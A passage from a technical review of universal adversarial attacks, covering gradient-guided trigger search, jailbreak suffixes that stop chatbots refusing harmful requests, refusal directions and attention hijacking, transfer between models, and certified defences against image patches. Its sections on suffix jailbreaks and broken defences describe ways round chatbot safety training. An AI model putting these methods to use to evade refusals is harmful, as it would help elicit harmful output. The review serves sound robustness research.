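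Wallace and colleagues tried this alternative, taking a small step and then switching to the nearest word, but it converged more slowly than the linear estimate. Behjati and colleagues had used a similar method for their universal attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a film-review classifier that labelled 91% of positive reviews correctly. Three-word triggers from the linear estimate cut this to 9%, while triggers from the nearest-word method cut it only to 68%.

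Because the estimate can be wrong, Wallace and colleagues use it only to make a shortlist, then measure the real loss of each candidate. In the toy example, a shortlist of two contains the words at 3 and 1, and their real losses of 4 and 0 determine which is chosen. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, calls this a hybrid with the speed of the estimate and the accuracy of direct checking. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) says the estimate "may be loose" and measures the real loss for the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position.

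The other remedy is to ignore distant words. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, considers only replacements close to the current token, because a linear estimate is most accurate there. The same problem appears outside security research, in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025). Its search for pairs of tokens with a chosen degree of similarity often failed to improve when it picked the tokens with the most negative gradients. The researchers compared this to taking steps that are too large, and they limited how negative the gradient could be. In the toy example, a limit that excluded the word at 3 would leave the right one.

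### Whether the gradient helps at all

If the search has to try out words anyway, an attacker might do as well with words picked at random. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested this too, by sampling words from the vocabulary and keeping those with the best real loss. Random search cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11%, almost as low as the 9% from the gradient. On negative reviews the gap was wider, with 20% for random search and 9% for the gradient.

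This was an easy test for random search because Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded. Random sampling will soon find negative words in a vocabulary taken from film reviews, and the trigger it found was "pointless sooooo lifeless". Even "bad bad bad", which Arockiaraj and colleagues chose by hand, cut accuracy to 38%. A trigger without sentiment words, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", would be harder to find by random sampling.

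Results for other models vary. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* counts how many edits an attacker needs to make a model score a bad text above a good one. Against a retrieval model, which finds passages relevant to a query, the attack took 63 changes on average with random edits and 16 with gradient-guided ones. Against a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, the gradient hardly helped, with 94 changes compared to 98 for random edits. Replacements suggested by a separate language model took only 49 and required no access to the reward model's parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair to random edits, since many of them alter a single character while the gradient-guided edits replace whole tokens.

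*P(Yes)* (2026) makes a similar comparison without an attacker, in searches for answers that a language model rates as correct. Choosing changes by gradient worked better than choosing them at random for some combinations of model and problem set and worse for others, and it took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. The paper also mentions an unpublished experiment in which a model fine-tuned for such searches solved 94.5% of 289 puzzles with gradient descent and search, but 75.1% without gradients. Training may therefore make a model's gradients more useful, though most of the models that attackers face had no such training.

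The largest reported drop in attack success from using gradients comes from Chen and colleagues, who searched for suffixes that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. On 50 requests, with three random seeds, their search without gradients succeeded 88.0% of the time on average. When they restored the gradients, the average fell to 42.7%, though the three runs varied widely (42%, 82% and 4%). The chatbot was also behind a filter that rejected improbable text. Gradients are less reliable when an attack must get past such a component, so the drop could be smaller for a chatbot without a filter.

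### Tokens that change when someone types them

Chen and colleagues also measured a more consistent effect. A search edits tokens, but the target system receives characters and splits them into tokens again, sometimes differently. For example, if the search puts the tokens "sun" and "day" side by side, the tokenizer may merge them into the single token "sunday", which has a different embedding, so the model receives an input that the search never tested.

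When Chen and colleagues stopped making sure that the two token sequences matched, the attack's average success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%, and none of the three runs exceeded 16%. A low success rate in such a test may therefore be due to a mistake in the experiment rather than a robust model.

Image attacks have a much milder version of this problem. To save a perturbed image as an ordinary file, the attacker has to round each pixel value to a whole number, which changes it by at most 0.5. Printing and photographing a patch distorts it more, but training it under random transformations makes it more robust to some of this distortion. These distortions are also mostly gradual, whereas a missing space can replace one token with an unrelated one.

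### Attacks on embeddings

Attackers who can feed vectors directly into the model can skip the discrete search. In an embedding-space attack, they follow the gradient to adjust the embeddings, much as an image attack adjusts pixels, and never convert the result back into words.

An attack that makes small changes to token embeddings can produce inputs that no one could type, because real tokens are much further apart. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures these distances in BERT-tiny, a small language model with 30,522 tokens. In the L-infinity norm, the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper studies embedding changes as small as 0.001, which is one-thirtieth of the distance between the closest pair. In images, neighbouring pixel values are only one step apart, and a universal perturbation with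 the usual limit can move each pixel by ten steps.

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that small embedding changes substantially altered a model's internal representations while the nearest token at each position stayed the same. Converting the altered vectors back into text would therefore recover the original sentence. Larger changes produce new tokens, but these seldom work as an attack. According to *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), replacing an optimised embedding with its nearest real tokens usually destroys its effect, because the replacement moves it too far for the attack to work.

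Nobody can type an embedding attack, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can carry it out, and any user can give continuous input to a model that also accepts images. Researchers mainly use embedding attacks as a quick test. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a set of six attacks that use real text, on 33 language models of modest size. The six text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on average, and the embedding attack took about 5.

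Models that resisted one type of attack tended to resist the other, with a correlation of 0.87 between the success rates. Sending each harmful request unaltered and counting how often the model complied ranked the models at least as well and took even less computation.

### Sturdier, or only harder to search

When an attack on a text model fails, either the model lacks the kind of weakness the attacker wants or the search missed it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguished these explanations by using test problems known to have a solution. They tried huge numbers of contexts on GPT-2, an early language model, until they found one that produced an unlikely next token. For instance, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket becomes likely. They then tested whether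 two published attack methods could find any context with the same effect.

The better method solved 11.1% of the problems and the other solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Every problem had a solution, so each failure meant the search had not found one. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger attacks would succeed on chatbots that resisted the methods of the time.

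*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient attacks on language models as "still unreliable", but attackers who adapted their methods to each defence broke all 12 defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of those defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with research on images, where gradient methods that need little computation break defences far more reliably than people can. With text, skilled people still often outdo automated attacks.

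The amount of searching also affects how robust a model appears. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares an ordinary retrieval model with one trained to resist random edits. With a small search budget, the trained model looked much more robust, but a larger budget removed much of its advantage. Chen and colleagues suspect that defences that randomly alter the input before the model reads it also look more robust than they are. Their search reduced most fixed defences to nearly 0% robustness but left the randomised ones above 60%. They think the true figure is much lower, because a suffix of the length they allowed can change what a request means. The argument is plausible, but they inferred that their search had missed successful attacks without finding those attacks.

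Some text models are still harder to fool than others, and weak searches can't explain all of the difference. Training the retrieval model against random edits raised the average number of random edits needed to fool it from 63 to 161. Random edits don't use gradients, so the training can't have worked just by making the gradients less informative. It didn't make the model safe, since the attack still succeeded in 94.8% of cases.

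The correlation that Beyer and colleagues found between the success rates of embedding-space and text attacks supports the same conclusion. Searching is easy in embedding space, so if text attacks failed only because the right words are hard to find, there would be little reason for the two rates to rise and fall together across models. The differences in robustness between models must be partly real. This doesn't make text models more robust than image models in general, and the broken defences suggest that much of text models' apparent robustness came from weak searches. Unless the insertion is short enough for a defender to check every case, a failed attack doesn't show that a better search would also have failed.

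## Why one patch or trigger works on many inputs and models

A search that averages over many inputs can find a universal attack only if one exists, and it isn't obvious why one should. A photograph of a dog has little in common with a photograph of a bus, yet adding the same faint pattern to each can change how a classifier labels both. Researchers have tried to explain this by the geometry of decision boundaries, competition between objects for a single label, shortcuts that models learn from their training data, and attention. Each explanation also matters for transfer, because an attack should work on a second model only if that model has the same weakness.

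### Directions that many images share

The shortest push that changes a classifier's answer to an image meets the decision boundary at a right angle. If these pushes pointed in unrelated directions for different images, the best universal perturbation would do no better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated that random noise needs an L2 norm of about 20,000 to change the answer for most images. Their universal perturbation for CaffeNet had a norm of 2,000 and changed about 85% of the answers, while random noise of the same norm changed 10%. This difference suggests that the pushes for different images point in related directions.

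To see how far the directions overlap, "Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest change that alters CaffeNet's label for each of many images, scaled each change to length one, and made these the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how much of the columns lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. When the columns are random, these values fall slowly because no direction matters much more than the others. For CaffeNet they fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounts for most of the changes. For a linear classifier with two labels, one direction would account for all of them, because its boundary is flat and the smallest change is always perpendicular to it.

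Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then took the 100 leading directions, out of more than 150,000 in a colour image of the usual size, and mixed them at random into a pattern of norm 2,000. Adding this pattern to images they hadn't used to find the directions changed the model's answer for nearly 38% of them. They hadn't optimised the pattern, so its advantage over ordinary noise must come from the shared directions. The search raises the rate to 85% by finding an especially good direction among them.

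The wrong answers also had a pattern. For each label, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which new label GoogLeNet gave to most of that label's images after the perturbation. The labels fell into separate groups, and most labels in each group led to the same wrong answer. The researchers suggest that these "dominant labels" occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. They didn't measure the regions, so this remains a guess. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe later work that found curved models of the boundary explain universal perturbations better than flat ones.

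### A refusal direction in language models

Language models also compute with vectors, so shared directions may matter for text too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied suffixes that stop chatbots from refusing harmful requests. It looked at activations, the vectors a model computes in its intermediate layers. The refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Earlier experiments showed that subtracting this vector makes a model refuse less, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

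Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves a request's activation against the refusal direction (the push) and how far it moves the activation perpendicular to that direction (the orthogonal shift). For example, if activations had only two coordinates and the refusal direction were (1, 0), a suffix that moved an activation from (4, 1) to (1, 3) would have a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 2.

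In one study, researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chat models, then tried the suffixes on the other requests. Suffixes that pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction worked on more requests. Shifts perpendicular to that direction had a smaller effect that varied between models. Requests were easier to attack if their activations lay less along the refusal direction before the suffix was added. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

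This explanation is like the one for images, because movement along one direction affects many inputs. However, the directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found lie in the image itself, so an attacker can add them to the pixels. The refusal direction lies inside the model, so an attacker has to find tokens that produce movement along it. The refusal direction also exists only in models that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can't explain why "zoning tapping fiennes" fools a classifier of film reviews.

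Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, suggested a different geometric explanation for the older model GPT-2, in which a nonsensical trigger acts as a stand-in for the text it is meant to elicit. In GPT-2's final layer, a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had built to make the model produce racist text lay close to racist sentences, including ones that were not used to find the trigger. Triggers about vaccines and the flat Earth lay close to text on those subjects, whichever side the text took.

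This evidence is fairly weak. Subhash and colleagues compressed vectors of 768 numbers before comparing them, and they warn that this can give an incomplete picture. The vaccine trigger also contains the word "vaccinated", which might place it near sentences about vaccines whether or not this closeness explains its effect.

### Competing for a single answer

Brown and colleagues attributed their patch's success to salience. A classifier has to give a single label even to a crowded scene, so it learns to label the most prominent item, and a patch can be more prominent to it than any real object. This would explain why the same patch works in almost any scene.

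Salience may also help explain why universal perturbations work, even though they are barely visible. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that such a pattern can dominate a picture. They compared logits, the scores a classifier gives each label before converting them into probabilities. In one example, they added two photographs together, and the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those for the first photograph and 0.19 with those for the second. The classifier gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, the sum kept the label of one of its photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of these it was the photograph whose logits had the higher correlation with those for the sum.

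They then replaced one photograph with a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion". The logits for the perturbed picture followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the original photograph. They concluded that "images behave like noise" to the perturbation. When the perturbation was made for a single image, the original photograph still dominated the logits, although the classifier's answer was wrong. An image-specific perturbation therefore seems to work only in combination with its image, while a universal one has features of its own. The main comparisons used only one photograph and one network. Untargeted universal perturbations also dominated the logits less strongly than targeted ones.

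The closest counterpart in text comes from models that answer a question by picking a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues built triggers that contain a fake answer, such as "january 2014", surrounded by other tokens. Placed before a paragraph, this trigger made a model give the fake answer to 44.0% of "when" questions. When they changed the date to "april 2015" and kept the surrounding tokens, the figure was 45.3%, so the particular date hardly mattered. When they cut each question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time. The model appears to pick a phrase of the right type in the right surroundings, and the trigger is a better match than the real answer. A film-review classifier doesn't have to choose one part of its input, so salience explains less about why triggers work on it.

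### Words that give away the label

Some triggers work because the model has learned a shortcut. The word "nobody", which made one model label 99.43% of entailed sentences as contradictions, is the clearest case. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in the training data by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the probability that a sentence pair contains the word $w$ and has the label $c$. The measure is zero if the word is equally common under every label. If a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of pairs containing a certain word are, the fraction is 2.7 and the measure is positive. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction.

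Wallace and colleagues also built attacks from these counts without searching for a trigger. They put "no", "tv" or "naked", which are among the words most strongly associated with contradiction, in front of sentences that followed from the ones they were paired with. One model's accuracy on these sentences fell from 89.46% to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Adding "no" might change the right answer, but adding "tv" has no obvious effect on it, so the model must be relying on the word's association with the label.

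The same models were much harder to fool on pairs that were actual contradictions, where the triggers cut accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models treat heavy word overlap between two sentences as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger can't share words with every first sentence, so it can't exploit this shortcut on every input. If they are right, a universal attack can exploit a shortcut only when the same words activate it in every input.

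Word counts explain less about the question-answering triggers. "Because" is the most characteristic word before answers to "why" questions, but one "who" trigger contains "how", which never appears within four tokens before the answer to a "who" question in the data. The researchers also made twenty triggers for each question type from the most characteristic words, and the best was only slightly more effective than the fake answer on its own.

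Image classifiers also learn associations that an attacker can exploit. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues connect universal perturbations to "non-robust features", patterns that help a model predict labels but that small changes can disturb. They also show perturbations aimed at "sea lion" that look something like a sea lion to a person. Learned associations are therefore a plausible explanation for both image and text attacks. The evidence is more direct for text because it is easy to count how often "nobody" appears with a label, and there is no such simple count for a pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

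### Suffixes that capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif looked for the cause inside a chat model in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using a single harmful instruction in each search. Their search method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 adaptation of the trigger search by Wallace and colleagues. They tested the suffixes on 741 instructions and defined a suffix's universality as the share on which it worked. Most suffixes worked on more than 2%, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

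A chat program adds a few template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from these tokens to the adversarial suffix, attacks that had worked almost always failed. Blocking other routes stopped them only occasionally. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffix therefore affects the reply mainly through these few tokens.

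The dominance score measures how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. This output is a sum of vectors, to which each earlier token contributes. If $s$ is the sum of the suffix's contributions and $y$ is the whole output, the score is

$$D = \frac{\langle s, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. If the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes, the output is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the instruction scores 0.25. The scores of all contributors add up to one.

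GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten instructions to comply. In some layers, the GCG suffixes accounted for nearly all of the output, while the harmful instruction contributed almost nothing.

Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score over several instructions and compared the average with the suffix's universality. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This leaves much of the difference in universality between suffixes unexplained. The trend remained when they used only attempts that ended in a refusal, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

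They also tested the explanation by weakening the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. They reduced the 1% of these contributions with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. On a set of 1,500 attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests of ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The test used existing attacks, so an attacker who knew about the change might do better.

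Attention can't be the whole explanation for text triggers. The film-review classifier fooled by "zoning tapping fiennes" was a recurrent network. Subhash and colleagues expected triggers to attract disproportionate attention in DistilBERT, a classifier that does use attention, but found no conclusive evidence that they did. Their ten-token trigger still cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 0.4%.

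### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers apply the same mechanism to images. They cut a picture into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each square as a token. Many also have a class token, which collects the information used to predict the final label. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes an adversarial patch in such a model as an "attention hijack" that steers the class token.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared a vision transformer with ResNet50, a convolutional network given the same training. Convolutional networks build up their answers from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A patch over a single square, about 0.5% of the image, fooled the transformer on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. The transformer was more robust than ResNet50 to ordinary damage such as noise. It gave little attention to squares damaged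 in this way but could give much more to adversarial ones.

Two further results suggest that attention is the cause. Smoothing the attention weights, so that no single square received most of the weight, made the transformer more robust. A network that used the same squares but no attention was fooled on about 31% of images, almost the same as ResNet50.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one square can draw attention from all the others. An attention layer computes a query and a key for each token, and each token gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match its query. In vision transformers, the queries often lie close together and far from the keys, so a patch whose key is moved towards the queries becomes the best match for nearly every token. Ordinary patch attacks make little use of this because the gradient through the attention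 weights is typically about twenty times weaker than the gradient through the content that the tokens pass on.

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a program that finds and labels every object in a picture. A patch that drew the model's attention to itself, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, cut one version's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 54 to 2. They did not count detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the loss came from the rest of the scene. Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch not to affect the detection of other objects in such a system. Lovisotto's patches were meant to hide objects instead, but they show that a small patch can affect distant parts of a picture.

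A patch can capture attention without working on many inputs. Lovisotto and colleagues made their patches for individual images. Gu and colleagues did the same and found that their patches hardly transferred to other images or models. Attention capture depends more on a model's architecture than on whether the input is an image or text, and so far only the suffix experiments link it to universality.

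### Transfer between models with similar training

Universal perturbations transfer fairly well between image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a pattern for each of six networks and tested it on the other five. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed for three of the patterns.

| Pattern made for | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
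| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 |

The pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the answers on each of the other five networks, and it changed the most on VGG-16, which has a similar architecture. All six networks were trained on the same ImageNet labels, so they may have learned similar features.

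Brown and colleagues trained patches on four ImageNet classifiers and tested them on a fifth, where the patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. A printed patch also had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

The early text triggers also transferred between models. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers such as "nobody" using two models, then tested them on a third with different embeddings. On entailed sentences, the third model lost 90 percentage points of accuracy on average, slightly more than the two used in the search. The shortcut explanation predicts this, because all three models learned from the same dataset.

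The question-answering triggers transferred less consistently. The "when" trigger succeeded on 44.0% of questions on its own model and on 18.0% to 31.4% on three other models. The "where" trigger fell from 46.7% to less than 10% on all three. One "why" trigger did better on an unseen model (49.7%) than on its own (31.6%). The trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 produce racist text worked almost as often on a larger GPT-2, and Subhash and colleagues found that it also worked on OPT-350M, which comes from a different developer.

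### Poor transfer to chat models

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that its suffixes transferred widely between chatbots. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Transfer was worst to models given preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other judges prefer. Triggers made using the combinations of models recommended in the GCG paper did not increase harmful answers from Llama2-7B-Chat or Gemma-7B. Triggers also didn't transfer reliably between Llama2-7B-Chat and the larger Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction.

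This may be partly because the search often fails. Even triggers that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and many searches on preference-trained models had produced nothing useful after 24 hours. A trigger that barely works on the model it was optimised on has little effect to transfer to others. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

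Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Triggers for these models also worked on new requests, including ones on subjects the search hadn't covered. A trigger can therefore be universal across inputs without being universal across models.

Later experiments show a similar gap. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix for Gemma-2-2B worked on 10 of the 22 requests used in the search and on 7 of 22 new ones. On the original 22 requests, it worked twice on Gemma-1.1-2B and never on the larger Gemma-2-9B. The numbers are small, but the drop between related models is large. Ball and colleagues found that transfer also depends on which model the suffix comes from. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama.

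Additional training can also stop attacks from transferring between two versions of one model. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between chat models and copies with a small add-on trained to defeat suffix attacks. Ordinary updates might disrupt suffixes less, since they aren't designed to defeat them.

The difference in transfer probably depends more on what the models learned than on whether their inputs are images or text. The trigger "nobody" transferred to an unseen model because that model had learned the same accidental association from the same data. A suffix against a chatbot has to overcome refusal training, which differs between developers and even between versions of one model. If that is the main reason, triggers that exploit a shared dataset should keep transferring between text models, while suffixes against refusals should transfer best between chatbots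 with similar safety training.

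## Certified defences against image patches

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that had the best reported results against 42-pixel square patches on ImageNet until other researchers found an attack that cut its accuracy to 14%. Certified defences rely on a proof instead. A certificate for a picture guarantees that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch contains and wherever it lies. This covers universal patches as well as patches made for a single picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a certificate.

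The proofs work because a patch covers only a small region. A certified defence runs the classifier on many partial views of the picture, such as narrow strips or copies with one area blanked out. A patch of known size can appear in only a limited number of strips, and if the blanked-out areas are large enough, at least one of them hides it completely. A view with no patch pixels is identical to the same view of the clean picture, so the attacker cannot influence it. The difficulty is basing the answer on these views without knowing which ones they are.

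This offers no protection against a universal perturbation, which changes every view. When Levine and Feizi attacked their defended model with small changes to all pixels, it did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi train a classifier to label a picture from a single vertical strip, with everything else blanked out. They run it on every possible strip and return the label with the most votes. If the strips are $s$ pixels wide and the patch is $m$ pixels wide, the patch can overlap at most $m+s-1$ strips. The attacker's best possible result is to take that many votes from the winning label $c$ and give them all to the runner-up $c'$. With $n_c$ for the number of votes for $c$, the answer is therefore safe if

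$$n_c > n_{c'} + 2(m+s-1)$$

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses strips 19 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. Strips wrap around from the right edge to the left, so there are 224 of them, one starting at each column. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps every strip that starts in one of its 32 columns or in the 18 columns before them, which makes 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. To certify the prediction, the winning label must lead by more than 100 votes, because each overlapped strip can move one vote from the winner to another label.

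Suppose "dog" gets 150 votes, "cat" gets 40 and other labels share the remaining 34. If an attacker turns 50 "dog" votes into "cat" votes, "dog" still wins by 100 to 90. If the count had been 140 to 60, the same attack would make "cat" win by 110 to 90. The attacker might not find a patch that turns all 50 votes, but the prediction can be certified only if it would hold even then.

The shape of the views strongly affects certified accuracy. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, designed for attackers who can change scattered pixels, classified random samples of individual pixels. They compared it with strips on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, against 5-by-5-pixel patches. Samples of 25 scattered pixels gave a certified accuracy of 13.28%, while strips four pixels wide gave 58.08%.

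Most of this follows from how often the patch overlaps the pixels given to the classifier. A strip four pixels wide contains 128 pixels, but the patch overlaps only 8 of the 32 strips, or 25%. A random sample of 25 pixels covers much less of the picture, yet about 46% of such samples include at least one patch pixel. To certify a prediction, the winning label needs half of the votes plus the share of affected samples, or about 96%. With 50 scattered pixels, that share rises to about 72%, so the winning label would need more than 100% of the votes, and the certified accuracy is zero.

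Strips are also few enough that the defence can try them all and count the votes exactly. Scattered pixels can be sampled in far too many ways for that, so the earlier defence has to estimate the vote. When Levine and Feizi sampled strips at random instead of trying them all, certified accuracy was 50.38%, so most of the improvement comes from using strips instead of scattered pixels, and a smaller part from exact counting.

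Salman and colleagues improved the method by changing the classifier. On ImageNet, against a 32-by-32-pixel patch, a small vision transformer reached a certified accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 18.3% for a convolutional network of similar size. The transformer was also about ten times faster because it can skip squares that are completely blank. A patch can still capture the transformer's attention, but only in strips that contain part of the patch.

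### Small receptive fields

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how many of a network's internal features a patch can affect. A convolutional network computes many local features, each from one region of the picture called its receptive field, and then averages them to choose a label. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture, so even a small patch lies in the receptive field of most features. In the paper's test, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9% of ImageNet pictures when a patch covered 3% of each picture.

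PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields, for example 17 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can overlap a 17-pixel window in 48 positions along each side of the picture, which amounts to about 5% of all windows. The few features it corrupts can outweigh the rest only if their values are extremely large, so PatchGuard detects and removes abnormally large values before combining the features. If an attacker keeps the corrupted values modest to avoid removal, they may be too weak to change the answer. The main drawback is lower ordinary accuracy, because features that each depend on so little of the picture are less informative.

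### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, the 2021 defence by Xiang and colleagues, works with any image classifier because it alters only the image. It masks different parts of the image and compares the resulting labels. The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is, as long as at least one mask in the set covers it completely.

There is no need to blank out all 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel patch one by one. On a picture 224 pixels wide, 36 masks are enough if each is somewhat larger than the patch. For a grid of six by six masks, the formula in PatchCleanser gives masks 64 pixels wide, spaced 33 pixels apart. A patch that starts in any column from 0 to 32 fits inside the first mask, a patch that starts in column 33 fits inside the second, and so on across the picture. The procedure then has three steps:

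1. Put each mask on the picture in turn and classify the 36 copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the majority's and add every mask to it in turn as a second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

To certify a clean test picture, the defender checks that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. Suppose a picture of a dog passes this check and an attacker then adds a patch to get the label "cat".

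At least one mask covers the patch. Under that mask, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the label is "dog". The first round therefore can't end in unanimous agreement on "cat".

If "cat" is a minority label, it must come from a masked copy in which some of the patch is still visible. One of the second masks covers the patch, leaving the clean picture with two masks on it, and the model labels it "dog" again. Because the second mask changed the label, "cat" fails the check.

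In the remaining case, "dog" is a minority label. Because one copy's mask hides the patch, that copy keeps the label "dog" under every second mask, and the procedure returns "dog" without reaching the third step. This holds however the attacker chose the patch, so full knowledge of the defence doesn't help.

In 2021, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchGuard, the best of the earlier defences that Xiang and colleagues compared, had a certified accuracy of 26.0%. Its clean accuracy was 54.6%, which is lower than PatchCleanser's certified accuracy.

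### Recovering the answer or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser guarantees the right answer under attack. Other certified defences guarantee only that they will raise an alarm when a patch has made the answer wrong. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can trigger the alarm every time, which is a serious problem in a self-driving car with no human driver to take over. An alarm is more useful at a checkpoint, where a guard can check the result.

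An alarm is also easier to certify, because one round of masks is enough. Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under each mask. If a patch then changes the label of the unmasked picture, the classifier still gives the right label when a mask covers the patch. The system can raise an alarm whenever the two labels differ. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 69.3% for this method on ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture. The method also raised false alarms on 16.0% of the clean pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. An actual attack got past the alarm on almost all of the pictures that the method couldn't certify.

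Zhou and colleagues' defence, HiCert, also certifies pictures that the classifier mislabels under some masks, provided its confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold such as 0.8. It raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked picture, or the same label with confidence below the threshold. A patch that makes the classifier mislabel a certified picture therefore sets off the alarm, because the masked copy that hides the patch gets either the right label, which differs from the unmasked picture's, or a wrong label with low confidence.

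With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy is 82.0%, almost equal to the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 82.5%, but it raises the alarm on 48.6% of the clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly. A threshold of 0.5 lowers the certified accuracy to 77.9% and the false alarms to 25.6%. A threshold of 1 would certify every picture by raising the alarm on all of them, so the certified accuracy of a defence that raises alarms means little without its false alarm rate.

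### Pictures that may already carry a patch

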